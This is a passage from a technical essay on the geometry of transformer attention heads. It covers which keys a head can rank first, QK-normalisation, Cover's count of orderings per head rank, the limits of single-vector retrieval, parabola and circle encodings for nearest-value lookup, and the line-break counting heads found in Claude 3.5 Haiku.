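Since |w|² is the same for every key, the key with the smallest |w − p|² − |p|² ranks first. Of two keys equally far from w, the longer one therefore ranks higher, and a short key surrounded by long ones may never rank first. If all the keys have the same length, the one nearest to w ranks first, so every distinct key ranks first at least when w points exactly at it.

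Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps, using the GPT-2 architecture with a width of only 8. They also trained a version without LayerNorm's scaling step. They ran both on 1,000 examples from a question-answering dataset and used the test by Grivas and colleagues to count unselectable keys among the vectors entering each attention layer.

| Unselectable keys (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
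|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 51.0 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| With scaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros were guaranteed, because vectors of equal length are always vertices of their convex hull, so the informative result is how many keys were unselectable without scaling. In a model with LayerNorm, the researchers also measured the vectors just before normalisation and found that 44.8, 28.5, 22.3 and 26.1% were unselectable. The model with scaling had lower training and test loss, but normalisation also makes training more stable, so unselectable keys may not explain the difference.

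Any practical language model is far wider than 8. Brody and colleagues caution that the effects appear mainly in small models, and they suspect that scaling matters less in wide ones because a key is less likely to fall inside the hull. The random-vector result supports this explanation, although trained keys are not random.

### Equal lengths can disappear inside the head

Their theorem allows w to be any direction in the full width of the model, and their measurements use keys that no head has projected yet. But in a head of rank r, w is limited to an r-dimensional subspace, and keys of equal length can have different lengths after projection.

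Suppose three keys are evenly spaced around the equator of the unit sphere, at (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), and a fourth is at the pole, (0, 0, 1). In three dimensions, all four are vertices of their convex hull. A rank-two head that ignores the last coordinate maps the fourth key to (0, 0), the centre of the triangle formed by the other three. As in Cover's picture, the head can never rank that key first.

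A head with 64 dimensions probably has few keys that can never be ranked first if its keys spread out in all of those dimensions, but they may not. In the models that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number, one direction accounted for nearly all of the score. Even if the remaining directions made a middle number's key a vertex, only a query with almost no component along the dominant direction could rank it first, and those models had no such queries.

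### Normalising inside the head

Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, equalises the lengths after the projection. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced it for translation. In a common form with a single learned multiplier γ, the score is

score = γ · (W_Q q / |W_Q q|)·(W_K k / |W_K k|).

The product of the two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. All keys now have equal length in the head's space, so every distinct normalised key is a vertex of their convex hull. A query pointing the same way as a key has a cosine of 1 with it and less with every other, so that key ranks first. This assumes that γ is positive and that W_Q can produce every direction in the head. Only the keys' normalisation matters here, since rescaling a query never changes the order.

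Developers adopted QK-norm for a different reason. During training, queries and keys can grow so long that softmax puts almost all the weight on one key and training becomes unstable. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use QK-norm. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of 40 technical reports, quotes the Qwen3 report's reason for adding it, "to ensure stable training". The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same reason for using it in a 688-billion-parameter model.

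The report on the small language model *IMU-1* (2026) uses one multiplier, which puts all the keys on a sphere, so every key is a vertex and stays selectable. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each coordinate, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Every key is still a vertex as long as no multiplier is zero.

Rotary position embeddings can undo this if they rotate the keys after the stretching. Suppose a head has two coordinates with multipliers 2 and 1. A key along the second coordinate has length 1, and four keys along the first have length 2. Rotating those four by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees puts them at the corners of a square. The square contains the shorter key however that key is rotated. With one multiplier for both coordinates, the keys still have equal lengths after rotation, so this problem can't arise.

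Another version normalises each token's keys across all heads together. *SwiftQK* (2026) calls this layerwise QK-norm and notes that several recent open model series use it. It fixes the combined length, but one head's part can still vary in length between tokens, so only the headwise version equalises key lengths within a head.

A key that can be ranked first may still get little attention weight. For a score of √n times the cosine between query and key, where n is the head dimension, *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) derives how far the top key's cosine must lead to guarantee it at least half the weight. With 1,000 keys and a head dimension of 64, it must exceed every other key's cosine by 0.86. A larger multiplier reduces the required lead.

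QK-norm also removes information that ordinary heads use. A key's length can indicate that a token matters to many queries, but after normalisation only the key's direction affects the score. Tao and colleagues tested this in models with 190 million parameters by swapping key lengths between texts while keeping the directions. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the one with QK-norm.

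Their larger models give indirect evidence on how much unselectable keys matter. At 190 million parameters, validation loss was 4.19 with standard attention and 4.10 with QK-norm, but at 7 billion it was 2.89 and 2.90. If unselectable keys seriously limited large models, QK-norm should have helped at 7 billion, unless removing key length cancelled the gain.

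## How many orderings a head of given rank can produce

The five keys of the running example have 120 possible orders. A rank-one head can produce two of them, and a rank-five head that gives each value its own axis can produce all 120. In 1967 Cover found the exact number for every rank in between. His example was an art judge who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. Each painting's attributes correspond to a projected key, and the judge's weights to the query's direction w.

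### Cover's count

Suppose n projected keys lie in r dimensions with no special alignments among them, a condition called general position. As w ranges over all directions, it produces exactly Q(n, r) orders without ties, where

Q(n + 1, r) = Q(n, r) + n·Q(n, r − 1).

The recurrence starts from Q(n, 1) = 2 for two or more keys on a line and Q(2, r) = 2 for two keys in any number of dimensions.

| Keys | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | All orders |
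|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |

If r is at least n − 1, every order is possible. A head of rank 64 can therefore produce every ordering of any 65 keys in general position.

The share of possible orders that a head of fixed rank can produce falls very quickly as the list of keys gets longer. At rank two, a head can produce n(n − 1) orders of n keys, so for 50 keys it can produce 2,450 out of about 3 × 10⁶⁴. With 1,000 keys, a head of rank 64 can produce roughly 10²⁷¹ orders out of more than 10²⁵⁶⁷.

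Cover also expresses this share as the probability of getting at most r − 1 tails when tossing n − 2 coins whose chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/n. For 1,000 keys, the expected number of tails is about 992 out of 998, so an attention head would need a rank of about 993 to produce even half of all orders.

### Why the recurrence holds

Two keys a and b tie when w lies on the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to a − b, and they swap places when w crosses it. The hyperplanes for all pairs of keys divide the space of directions into cones. No two keys swap inside a cone, so each cone corresponds to one order.

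In a plane, these hyperplanes are lines through the origin. Five keys form ten pairs, and ten different lines cut the plane into 20 sectors. With value and place of arrival as coordinates, the five keys of the running example have exactly 20 possible orders, one for each sector. If the second coordinate comes from a query bias, w can turn through only half of the plane. It then crosses each line once and passes through 11 orders.

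In more dimensions the hyperplanes cross each other, so the cones are harder to count. Adding a new key x to n existing keys adds n hyperplanes, one for its ties with each existing key. The old hyperplanes cut the hyperplane where x ties with an existing key a into Q(n, r − 1) pieces, because inside it the old keys behave like n keys in one dimension fewer. Each piece splits one old cone in two.

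Keys a and b tie with each other wherever the new key x ties with both, so two new hyperplanes can meet only on an old boundary, never inside a cone. The new key therefore adds exactly n·Q(n, r − 1) cones.

Cover's definition of general position rules out three keys on a line, four in a plane and so on, up to the dimension of the space. This doesn't guarantee the maximum number of orders. No three corners of a square lie on a line, but a square allows only 8 orders instead of 12, because its opposite sides are parallel and two pairs of keys swap at the same moment. Smith (2014) uses a stricter condition that excludes such coincidences, and also proves that no layout can exceed Q(n, r). Swapping the arrival times of 5 and 9, as in the previous section, leaves only six different directions among the ten differences between keys, so the number of orders drops from 20 to 12.

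### The same number of orders, but different ones

Every layout in general position produces the same number of orders, but the orders themselves can differ. Cover's quadrilateral and his triangle with an inner point each produce 12 orders, yet no relabelling of the keys turns one set into the other. The triangle's inner key is never first or last, whereas every key of the quadrilateral is first in some order.

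A head may therefore be able to produce many orderings but not the ones a particular task needs. If 50 keys lie on a circle with slightly uneven gaps, a rank-two head can put any key first and can produce 2,450 orderings. But only neighbouring keys can take the top two places together, so the head can put just 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs on top.

### The rank that a task requires

A designer usually starts with the orders a task needs and wants to know the smallest rank that can produce them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a definition for this. Let A be a table with one row per query and one column per key, where a larger entry means that the query should rank that key higher. The row-wise order-preserving rank of A is the smallest rank of a matrix B such that

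B_ij > B_ik whenever A_ij > A_ik.

B is the table of scores. A head of rank r can only produce score tables of rank r or less, and any table of rank r can be factored into query vectors and key vectors with r entries each. The definition therefore gives the smallest head rank when the designer can choose both encodings.

If the queries together require all n! orders, the head needs rank n − 1. For five keys that is four, one less than in the design with a separate axis for each value. The fifth dimension only lets the head raise or lower all five scores by the same amount, which doesn't change their order.

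Often a task only divides the keys into wanted and unwanted ones for each query. Write +1 for wanted and −1 for unwanted. The sign rank of this table is the lowest rank of a real matrix whose entries have the same signs. Weller and colleagues prove that

sign rank − 1 ≤ order-preserving rank ≤ sign rank.

The upper bound holds because a matrix with the right signs gives wanted keys positive scores and unwanted keys negative ones, which ranks them correctly. For the lower bound, suppose a score table ranks every wanted key above every unwanted one. Subtracting from each row a threshold between the two groups gives every entry the right sign. The subtracted matrix is constant along each row, so it has rank one, and subtracting it raises the rank of the table by at most one.

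Adding a constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so an attention head never needs the threshold. The relevant rank for attention is therefore the order-preserving rank, although mathematical results usually concern sign rank. Sign rank is hard to compute for most tables, but mathematicians know it for some important patterns.

### Any k keys on top

Suppose each query specifies k keys, and the head must rank them above all the others, in any order among themselves. In exact arithmetic, a rank of 2k is enough for any number of keys. For example, a head of rank 4 can handle all 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 keys.

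The construction places the keys on the moment curve. Each key gets its own number t and the vector (t, t², t³, …), with 2k entries. Its score is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the entries of w. If the wanted keys have the numbers s₁ to s_k, the query uses the polynomial

−(t − s₁)²·(t − s₂)²·…·(t − s_k)².

This is zero at every wanted key and negative at every other key. Its constant term is the same for all keys, so leaving it out of the query does not change their order.

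For k = 1, the keys lie on the parabola with points (t, t²), and the polynomial becomes 2st − t², the same score as in the position lookup described earlier. For a query that should score key 5 highest, w is (10, −1). Every other key lies above the tangent to the parabola at (5, 25), and each unit of height above this line lowers a key's score by one.

| Key | Point on the parabola | Height above the tangent | Score |
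|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 4) | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | (3, 9) | 4 | 21 |
| 5 | (5, 25) | 0 | 25 |
| 6 | (6, 36) | 1 | 24 |
| 9 | (9, 81) | 16 | 9 |

Every key has its own tangent, so every key can come first, however many there are.

For k = 2, suppose the query should score keys 3 and 9 highest, though they are not neighbours. The keys now have four entries, and w = (648, −198, 24, −1). Keys 3 and 9 both score 729, while 2, 5 and 6 score 680, 665 and 648. Four dimensions therefore remove the restriction to neighbouring pairs that applies on a circle.

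A rank below 2k is generally too small for a head to put every set of k keys on top. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. No query can rank all of one group above all of the other, because a point in both hulls would need two different scores. With d = 2k − 1 there are 2k + 1 such points, so one of the groups has at most k members. If there are enough other keys, adding some of them to that group gives a set of k keys that the head can't put on top. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) credits Martínez-Sandoval and Padrol with the result that the minimum rank is exactly 2k once there are at least 2k + 2 keys.

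The same work uses a version of the curve built from sines and cosines, which gives every key the same length without extra dimensions. Normalising the keys therefore doesn't raise the minimum rank.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding results for sign rank. The sign rank is at most 2k + 1 when each query has at most k wanted keys, and exactly 2k + 1 when the table contains every set of k keys and there are at least 3k + 1 keys. This is one more than the order-preserving rank. But the difference between wanted and unwanted scores can be tiny. For pairs among 1,000 keys of unit length, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the construction they analyse.

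### An experiment with freely chosen vectors

Weller and colleagues studied search engines that represent each document and each query by one vector, called an embedding, and rank documents by dot product. An attention head computes the same kind of score, with projected keys in place of documents. The first version of their paper based its limit on sign rank alone. In the current version, they acknowledge that for sets of k documents the sign rank depends only on k, so the main limit now requires a margin.

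They also tested how many documents vectors of a given dimension can handle in practice. They started with random unit vectors for n documents and for one query per pair of documents, then adjusted all the vectors directly by gradient descent. No text or neural network restricted the vectors, and the optimisation used the same queries as the test. They increased n until the optimisation could no longer rank the right two documents highest for every query.

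| Dimensions | Documents at which it failed | Pairs to rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 36 | 630 |
| 20 | 120 | 7,140 |
| 30 | 261 | 33,930 |
| 45 | 626 | 195,625 |

A cubic curve fits the results closely. It predicts failure at about 4 million documents when extended to 1,024 dimensions, and at 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent all combinations at the scale of the web.

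The first row of the table casts doubt on that conclusion. Four dimensions are enough for every pair among any number of documents, even with unit vectors, but the optimisation failed at 10 documents. The curve therefore describes what this training method can find with finite precision, and a better method could shift it. The conclusion also relies on extrapolating the curve to 4,096 dimensions, about 90 times the largest dimension tested.

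Bangachev and colleagues found that the training objective makes a large difference. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a loss that compares each query's wanted documents with all the others through a softmax. With a sigmoid loss, which evaluates each query-document pair separately, Bangachev and colleagues obtained correct rankings in much smaller dimensions within 100,000 training steps. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this result and treat the difference as an open question about what training can learn.

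### Does dimension explain the failures of real search models?

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every pair of them.

The best single-vector model placed 18.9% of the right documents in its top 100, while BM25, an older method that matches words, placed 93.6%. On a small version with just the 46 documents, the best single-vector model placed 54.3% of the right documents in its top two.

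Performance improved with dimension in most models, which is consistent with a geometric limit. But the free vectors needed only 12 dimensions to represent every pair among 46 documents, while the real models had up to 4,096. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on the test queries, a 32-dimensional version put 98.4% of the right documents in the top 10. So 32 dimensions were enough to represent the answers, even when a language model computed the vectors from text.

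Training on similar queries with different attributes helped very little, with a best result of 2.8% in the top 10. Weller and colleagues take this as evidence that the task is intrinsically hard and not just unfamiliar, but it could also mean that the model failed to learn a rule that works for new attributes. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) later found in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that fine-tuning for the task could recover much of the gap.

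*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent replies that also attribute the difficulty of LIMIT mainly to causes other than geometry, such as relevant documents getting lost among many others. It proves that learning a useful single-vector model can be hard for a broad class of methods even when suitable vectors exist. It also finds that, on realistic benchmarks, trained models often perform far below what their document vectors would allow. This evidence suggests that learning is the main obstacle on LIMIT.

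### Tasks that need exponentially many dimensions

Other tables of wanted keys have a very large sign rank. Agarwal and colleagues use one to compare single-vector search with multi-vector search, which represents each query and each document by several vectors. A multi-vector model finds each query vector's largest dot product with any of the document's vectors, then averages these maxima.

In their construction, a query has m requirements, and a document can satisfy each one in any of 4m² ways. For example, a shopper might accept several colours and several fabrics but require an acceptable one of each. The query has one vector per requirement, and the maximum for that vector shows whether the document satisfies the requirement in at least one way. The average of these maxima reaches its full value only if the document satisfies every requirement.

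The multi-vector model needs a total number of entries that grows in proportion to m⁶. A single-vector model needs a dimension that grows exponentially with m, because the table's sign rank does. No training method can avoid this geometric limit. But the instances in the proof are enormous. Even with two requirements, each document would be a string of about 772 million bits.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) showed earlier that approximating some multi-vector scores with single vectors can require a very large dimension. Agarwal and colleagues show that single vectors can still rank the documents in Jayaram's example correctly, with a dimension equal to the number of bits in a document. A low-rank score can therefore order documents correctly even when it can't approximate the original scores.

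Agarwal and colleagues also built a shopping benchmark, ANDOR, and fine-tuned a model that produces single-vector and multi-vector embeddings from the same network. The multi-vector version placed about twice as many of the right products in the top two. They call this comparison their strongest evidence of a fundamental gap in what the two kinds of embedding can represent. Yet they also point out that every test query has exactly two correct products, so five dimensions would be enough for the test table. The single-vector version had 2,048. The five-dimension bound doesn't cover the other queries an embedding model has to handle, including ones that match hundreds of products. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the single-vector version did worse because of a limit on what it can represent or because the task was hard to learn.

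### What carries over to attention heads

The geometric results apply to attention, with the rank of the head in place of the embedding dimension. In exact arithmetic, a head of rank 64 can score any chosen set of up to 32 keys above all the others, and a head of rank 2 can do this for any single key. These results assume that the key vectors can be chosen freely, which isn't the case in a trained model.

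The scores on LIMIT are much weaker evidence about attention, because a single-vector search model must compress a whole document into one vector, while a transformer keeps a separate key for every token and can compare them using many heads. The multi-vector score isn't bilinear in whole queries and documents, so the exponential gap isn't evidence that a transformer needs an exponentially large head for the same task.

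Attention also differs from search in that the keys available to a head change from text to text, while a search engine usually has a fixed collection of documents. This makes some tasks harder. In the running example, the successor of 3 is 5, but it is 6 if the text lacks 5, and 9 if the text lacks both 5 and 6.

Since removing keys doesn't change the order of those that remain, the query must rank 5 above 6, 6 above 9, and 9 above both 2 and 3. The parabola query for 5 puts 5 first, but its full order is 5, 6, 3, 2, 9. In a text without 5 and 6, the head would select 3 instead of 9.

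## Nearest in value: keys placed on a curve

The order 5, 6, 3, 2, 9 ranks the keys by distance from 5, though it is wrong for the successor of 3. Placing keys on a parabola therefore lets any key come first and also gives the whole ordering for the task "nearest in value", with a score matrix of rank two.

One number per key isn't enough to rank keys by nearness, because a rank-one score never puts a middle key first. With the plain product q·k and a query of 3, the keys 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 score 6, 9, 15, 18 and 27, so the head attends most to key 9, the farthest from the query. A nearness score has to rise until k reaches q and fall after that.

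### The quadratic lift

The negative of the squared distance has this shape:

−(q − k)² = −q² + 2qk − k².

The term −q² is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. The rest of the score is the dot product (2q, 1)·(k, −k²). The second coordinate of the key vectors moves them from the number line onto a downward-opening parabola. For a query of 3, the query vector is (6, 1).

| Key | Key vector | Score | Squared distance from 3 | Softmax weight |
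|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, −4) | 8 | 1 | 0.265 |
| 3 | (3, −9) | 9 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 5 | (5, −25) | 5 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 6 | (6, −36) | 0 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 9 | (9, −81) | −27 | 36 | 0.0000 |

Each score is 9 minus the squared distance, so the order is 3, 2, 5, 6, 9, as the task requires.

For two keys a and b with a larger than b, key a comes ahead exactly when 2q(a − b) > a² − b². Dividing by a − b gives q > (a + b)/2, so two keys swap places when the query passes the midpoint between them. The ten pairs of keys in the example have only eight different midpoints, because 2 and 6 have the same midpoint as 3 and 5, and 2 and 9 have the same midpoint as 5 and 6. As the query rises from below 2 to above 9, the keys therefore take nine different orders.

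Two keys tie when the query is midway between them, as 3 and 5 do for a query of 4. A small shift in the query breaks the tie. If the query vector is (8.2, 1) instead of (8, 1), key 5 scores 16 and key 3 scores 15.6.

### What changes with the query

W and the arch stay fixed, and the query only sets the direction along which the keys are scored, so the head doesn't build a new measure of distance for each query. This change of direction is all that "query-dependent geometry" means here. For q = 0, the direction (0, 1) points straight up, and the highest point of the arch is at k = 0. As q grows, the direction tilts to the right, and the point of the arch farthest along it moves to k = q.

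The model needs the square of k before the head compares anything. If the model has a learned vector for each number, that vector can store the square. Otherwise a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, can compute it. Yang and colleagues show how such a layer can reproduce any function made of finitely many straight pieces. Nine pieces can match the squares of 0 to 9 exactly, with slight errors between whole numbers, and their construction uses ten hidden units to do this.

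W can also contain a fixed offset. Suppose the query token supplies (q, 1), the key token supplies (k, k²), and W has the rows (2, 0) and (2c, −1). The score is then

2(q + c)k − k²,

and the head ranks keys by their distance from q + c. Yang and colleagues use c = −1 on positions to make each token attend to the one before it.

### From counting orders to looking things up

The lift is older than transformers. In the last part of his 1967 paper, Cover asks how many ways there are to rank n points by their distance from a point p that can lie anywhere. He observes that x is closer to p than y exactly when

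(−p, 1)·(x, ½|x|²) < (−p, 1)·(y, ½|y|²).

This is the score above, negated and halved. Ordering points by distance in d dimensions is therefore the same as ordering lifted points along a direction in d + 1 dimensions, and his formula Q(n, d + 1) gives the number of orders. Five points in a plane have up to 20 orders by projection onto a line but up to 72 by distance, counting nearest-first and farthest-first orders separately.

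Cover treats ranking by distance as one case of a more general method, which applies any fixed nonlinear map to the points and ranks the results along a direction. A key encoding is such a map, so his count of orderings applies when the encoded keys are in general position.

Theorists use the lift for lookup by index, where a token holds a number q and the head must fetch the content at position q. Yang and colleagues credit Barceló and colleagues with including both j and j² in the code for position j for this purpose. Position q then scores higher than any other position j by (q − j)², which is at least 1 because q and j are different whole numbers.

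This margin holds at any length, and scores drop so fast with distance that more distant positions get little softmax weight. If every whole number is present as a key, the wanted key gets at least 56% of the weight however long the text is. Multiplying the query by 10 raises this to 99.99%. If q isn't a whole number, the margin shrinks. For q = 3.4, without that scaling, position 3 leads position 4 by only 0.2.

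Yang and colleagues compare four codes for the same lookup. The codes differ in size and in what the head does when the wanted key is missing. Missing keys rarely matter for positions, but they do matter for values because a text seldom contains every number.

| Code | Entries for N positions | Lead of the wanted key | If the wanted key is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis per position | N | 1 | All other keys tie |
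| Almost orthogonal vectors | Proportional to log N | At least 0.5 | The order is arbitrary |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | Shrinks as N grows | A close key wins, but not always the nearest |
| Parabola | 2 | 1 | The nearest key wins |

The almost orthogonal vectors are random lists of plus and minus signs, scaled to length one. Two of them usually have a dot product near zero. The number of entries they need grows with the logarithm of the number of positions, but the constant in front of the logarithm is large. For the lead of 0.5, the formula that Yang and colleagues give requires about 1,460 entries at 1,000 positions and about 2,790 at a million. At 1,000 positions, that is more than the 1,000 entries needed to give each position its own axis.

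### Keys on a circle

The parabola isn't the only suitable curve. Give each value v an angle θ_v, and use (cos θ_v, sin θ_v) as the vector for both queries and keys. The score is then

cos θ_q cos θ_k + sin θ_q sin θ_k = cos(θ_q − θ_k),

again with rank two. It is highest when the angles agree and falls as they move apart, up to half a turn. A single pair of coordinates in a rotary embedding does the same thing with positions.

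The table shows the scores when each unit of value takes up 18 degrees, and when it takes up 36.

| Key | Query 3, 18° per unit | Query 3, 36° per unit | Query 9, 36° per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.951 | 0.809 | −0.309 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.809 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| 6 | 0.588 | −0.309 | −0.309 |
| 9 | −0.309 | −0.809 | 1.000 |

At 18 degrees per unit, the keys span 126 degrees, less than half the circle, and every query ranks them by distance. At 36 degrees per unit, they span 252 degrees, and the values wrap around. A query of 9 then gives keys 2 and 6 the same score, although 2 is more than twice as far away. This wraparound is desirable for hours on a clock or months of the year. For ordinary numbers, the head gets the full ordering right only if the whole range fits within half a turn. Selecting an exact match only requires that no two values share an angle.

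Wider spacing on the circle increases the margin between neighbouring values, from 0.049 at 18 degrees per unit to 0.191 at 36. The parabola's margin is 1 for any range, but its keys grow with the square of the value. The key for 9 has length 81.5, while every key on the circle has length 1. Multiplying the circle's scores by about 20 would also give a margin of 1 at 18 degrees, but the factor has to increase as more values share the half turn.

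Keys on the circle all have the same length, so rescaling every key to length one before taking the dot product, as query-key normalisation does, does not change their ordering. On the parabola, the same rescaling turns the keys into (1, −k)/√(1 + k²). The query (6, 1) then gives key 2 a score of 1.79 and key 3 only 0.95, so the head picks the wrong key.

A different query can partly restore the nearest-first order. Rescaling moves the parabola's keys onto a circle at unequal angles. The query (1, −3) points directly at key 3 and ranks it first, but the order is 3, 5, 2, 6, 9. Key 5 comes ahead of key 2 because the angles between successive values shrink as the values grow. If the text lacked a 3, the head would rank 5 first, even though 5 is two units from 3 and 2 is only one unit away.

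The layer-norm hash in Yang and colleagues' comparison uses the same geometry. It normalises the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), so multiplying x and 1 by a common factor leaves the result unchanged. This helps because a head that counts by averaging often produces x/i and 1/i instead of x. But the keys are so crowded that at position 100, the best wrong position scores only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ less than the right one, out of a maximum of 4.

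Barceló and colleagues use unequal spacing to make the next position closer than any earlier one. They number positions from zero and place position i at an angle of 18·(1 − 2⁻ⁱ) degrees, so that each step is half as long as the one before. Position 3, for example, is 1.125 degrees from position 4 and 2.25 degrees from position 2. A second term of plus or minus 10 excludes the current position by favouring odd positions for even queries and even positions for odd queries.

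### Nearest among vectors

The lift works unchanged when queries and keys are vectors with m entries:

−|q − k|² = −|q|² + 2q·k − |k|².

The query becomes (2q, 1) and the key becomes (k, −|k|²), which uses rank m + 1. If all keys have the same length, |k|² cancels too, so rank m is enough, as for keys on a circle, where m = 2.

The extra coordinate can let a query put a key first when no query could do so without it. Swapping the arrival times of keys 5 and 9 puts key 5 at (5, 3), inside the convex hull of the others. The table gives the scores for a query at that point.

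| Key | Coordinates | Plain dot product | Score after the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 2) | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 27 | 29 |
| 5 | (5, 3) | 34 | 34 |
| 6 | (6, 5) | 45 | 29 |
| 9 | (9, 1) | 48 | 14 |

The plain dot product ranks 9 first. After the lift, the points lie on a dome where every key is a vertex, and the key that coincides with the query ranks first.

In general, no encoding avoids the extra dimension. By Cover's formula, the number of orders that a head of rank r can produce for n keys grows like n to the power 2(r − 1). The number of distance orders in m dimensions grows like n to the power 2m, provided the points have no special alignments. With enough keys, a head of rank m therefore cannot produce every distance order, whatever vectors the designer chooses. This bound applies to the full ordering; selecting an exact match takes only rank two, if each possible vector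 has its own point on a parabola. If m + 1 exceeds the head dimension, the computation has to be split across several heads.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that a trained language model uses such a layout. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly. To do so, it must compute how many characters the current line already contains and how long the earlier lines were, since neither number appears in the text.

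The researchers averaged the model's token vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages, and in those dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve somewhat like a helix. A linear fit also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit doesn't show that a model stores a number along a straight line.

The model also relies on this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional part of the vectors, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the line held 42 characters, replacing that part with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line.

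There is less evidence for other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* finds features in open models that respond most at one position in the line and less on either side, as expected from a curve. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a result contrary to Anthropic's. It is therefore unclear how widely the finding holds.

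Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the character count with the line width. The query comes from the current token, which carries the character count i. The key comes from an earlier line-break token, which carries the width k of the line it ended. Gurnee and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise each count and each width, then passed the classifiers' directions through the head's query and key matrices. If the head matches the two numbers, the count and width directions should line up after this step.

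They do, according to measurements in the later archival version, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). In the full token vectors, count and width directions agree best when i equals k, but the highest cosine is only about 0.25. In the space of one boundary head, the highest cosine is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer shows almost no pattern. The boundary head's W thus shifts one curve along the other, as the offset c did above, so that the score is high when the line is nearly full.

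This works only because the curve has a special shape. Rotating a circle moves every point along it by the same amount, and rotation is linear. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most curves with strong bends allow no such linear map. A curve built from several circles, each turning at its own speed, does allow one. It also fits the model's curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible fit with the same number of dimensions.

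A single circle would probably be too coarse. With 150 counts spread over half a turn, the cosine for an exact match exceeds that for a neighbouring count by only 0.0002. Adding faster circles sharpens the peak but also makes the score rise again further out, an effect the researchers call ringing. For example, if a second and a third circle turn two and three times as fast as the first, and the score is the average of the three cosines, the lead over a neighbouring count is nearly five times larger. But a key 99 counts away then scores about 0, which is higher than the −0.44 for a key only 62 counts away.

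A head whose scores show ringing can select the nearest key without ordering the other keys by distance. Gurnee and colleagues also see ringing in the boundary heads' scores, and argue that softmax makes it harmless because the false peaks are much lower than the true one.

The study is weaker evidence that the head ranks several values by nearness. In fixed-width text, all earlier lines have similar lengths, so the line-break keys encode nearly the same number. The head mostly has to set how much weight a line break gets compared with ordinary tokens. The cosines also leave out vector lengths, which affect the attention scores.

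The output of one boundary head isn't enough to determine how much room is left. The researchers found that a single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, as expected from a score that peaks in between and falls on both sides. The model resolves this ambiguity by using sets of about three heads with different offsets. One head's output varies most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 remaining characters, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs separates all the values from 0 to 20.

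## The smallest key above a threshold

To sort a list in ascending order, a model that has just written 3 must find its successor, the smallest number in the list above 3. A greedy rule for giving change must instead find the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, describe the two tasks in these terms and note that one attention layer is enough for either. In exact arithmetic, a single head of rank two can find every successor, but only with an unusual key encoding.

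### The order that a threshold demands

Suppose the keys are whole numbers from 1 to n, the query carries a threshold t, and a text may contain any subset of the numbers. The query must then rank the keys in the order

t + 1, t + 2, …, n, then everything at or below t.

Suppose a text has only two keys. If both are above t, the smaller one must score higher. If only one is above t, that one must score higher. The score must therefore rank the keys above t from smallest to largest, followed by the keys at or below t in any order.

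With a threshold of 3, this ranks the running example's keys 5, 6, 9, then 3 and 2 in either order, so only two of the 120 possible orders qualify.

If no key is above the threshold t, a head must still put its weight on some key, so it selects one at or below t. A designer can prevent this with a token that every text contains, such as a start marker. If the marker ranks below n but above t, it comes first exactly when no key is above the threshold, and later layers can detect it.

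### Two thresholds are too many for rank one

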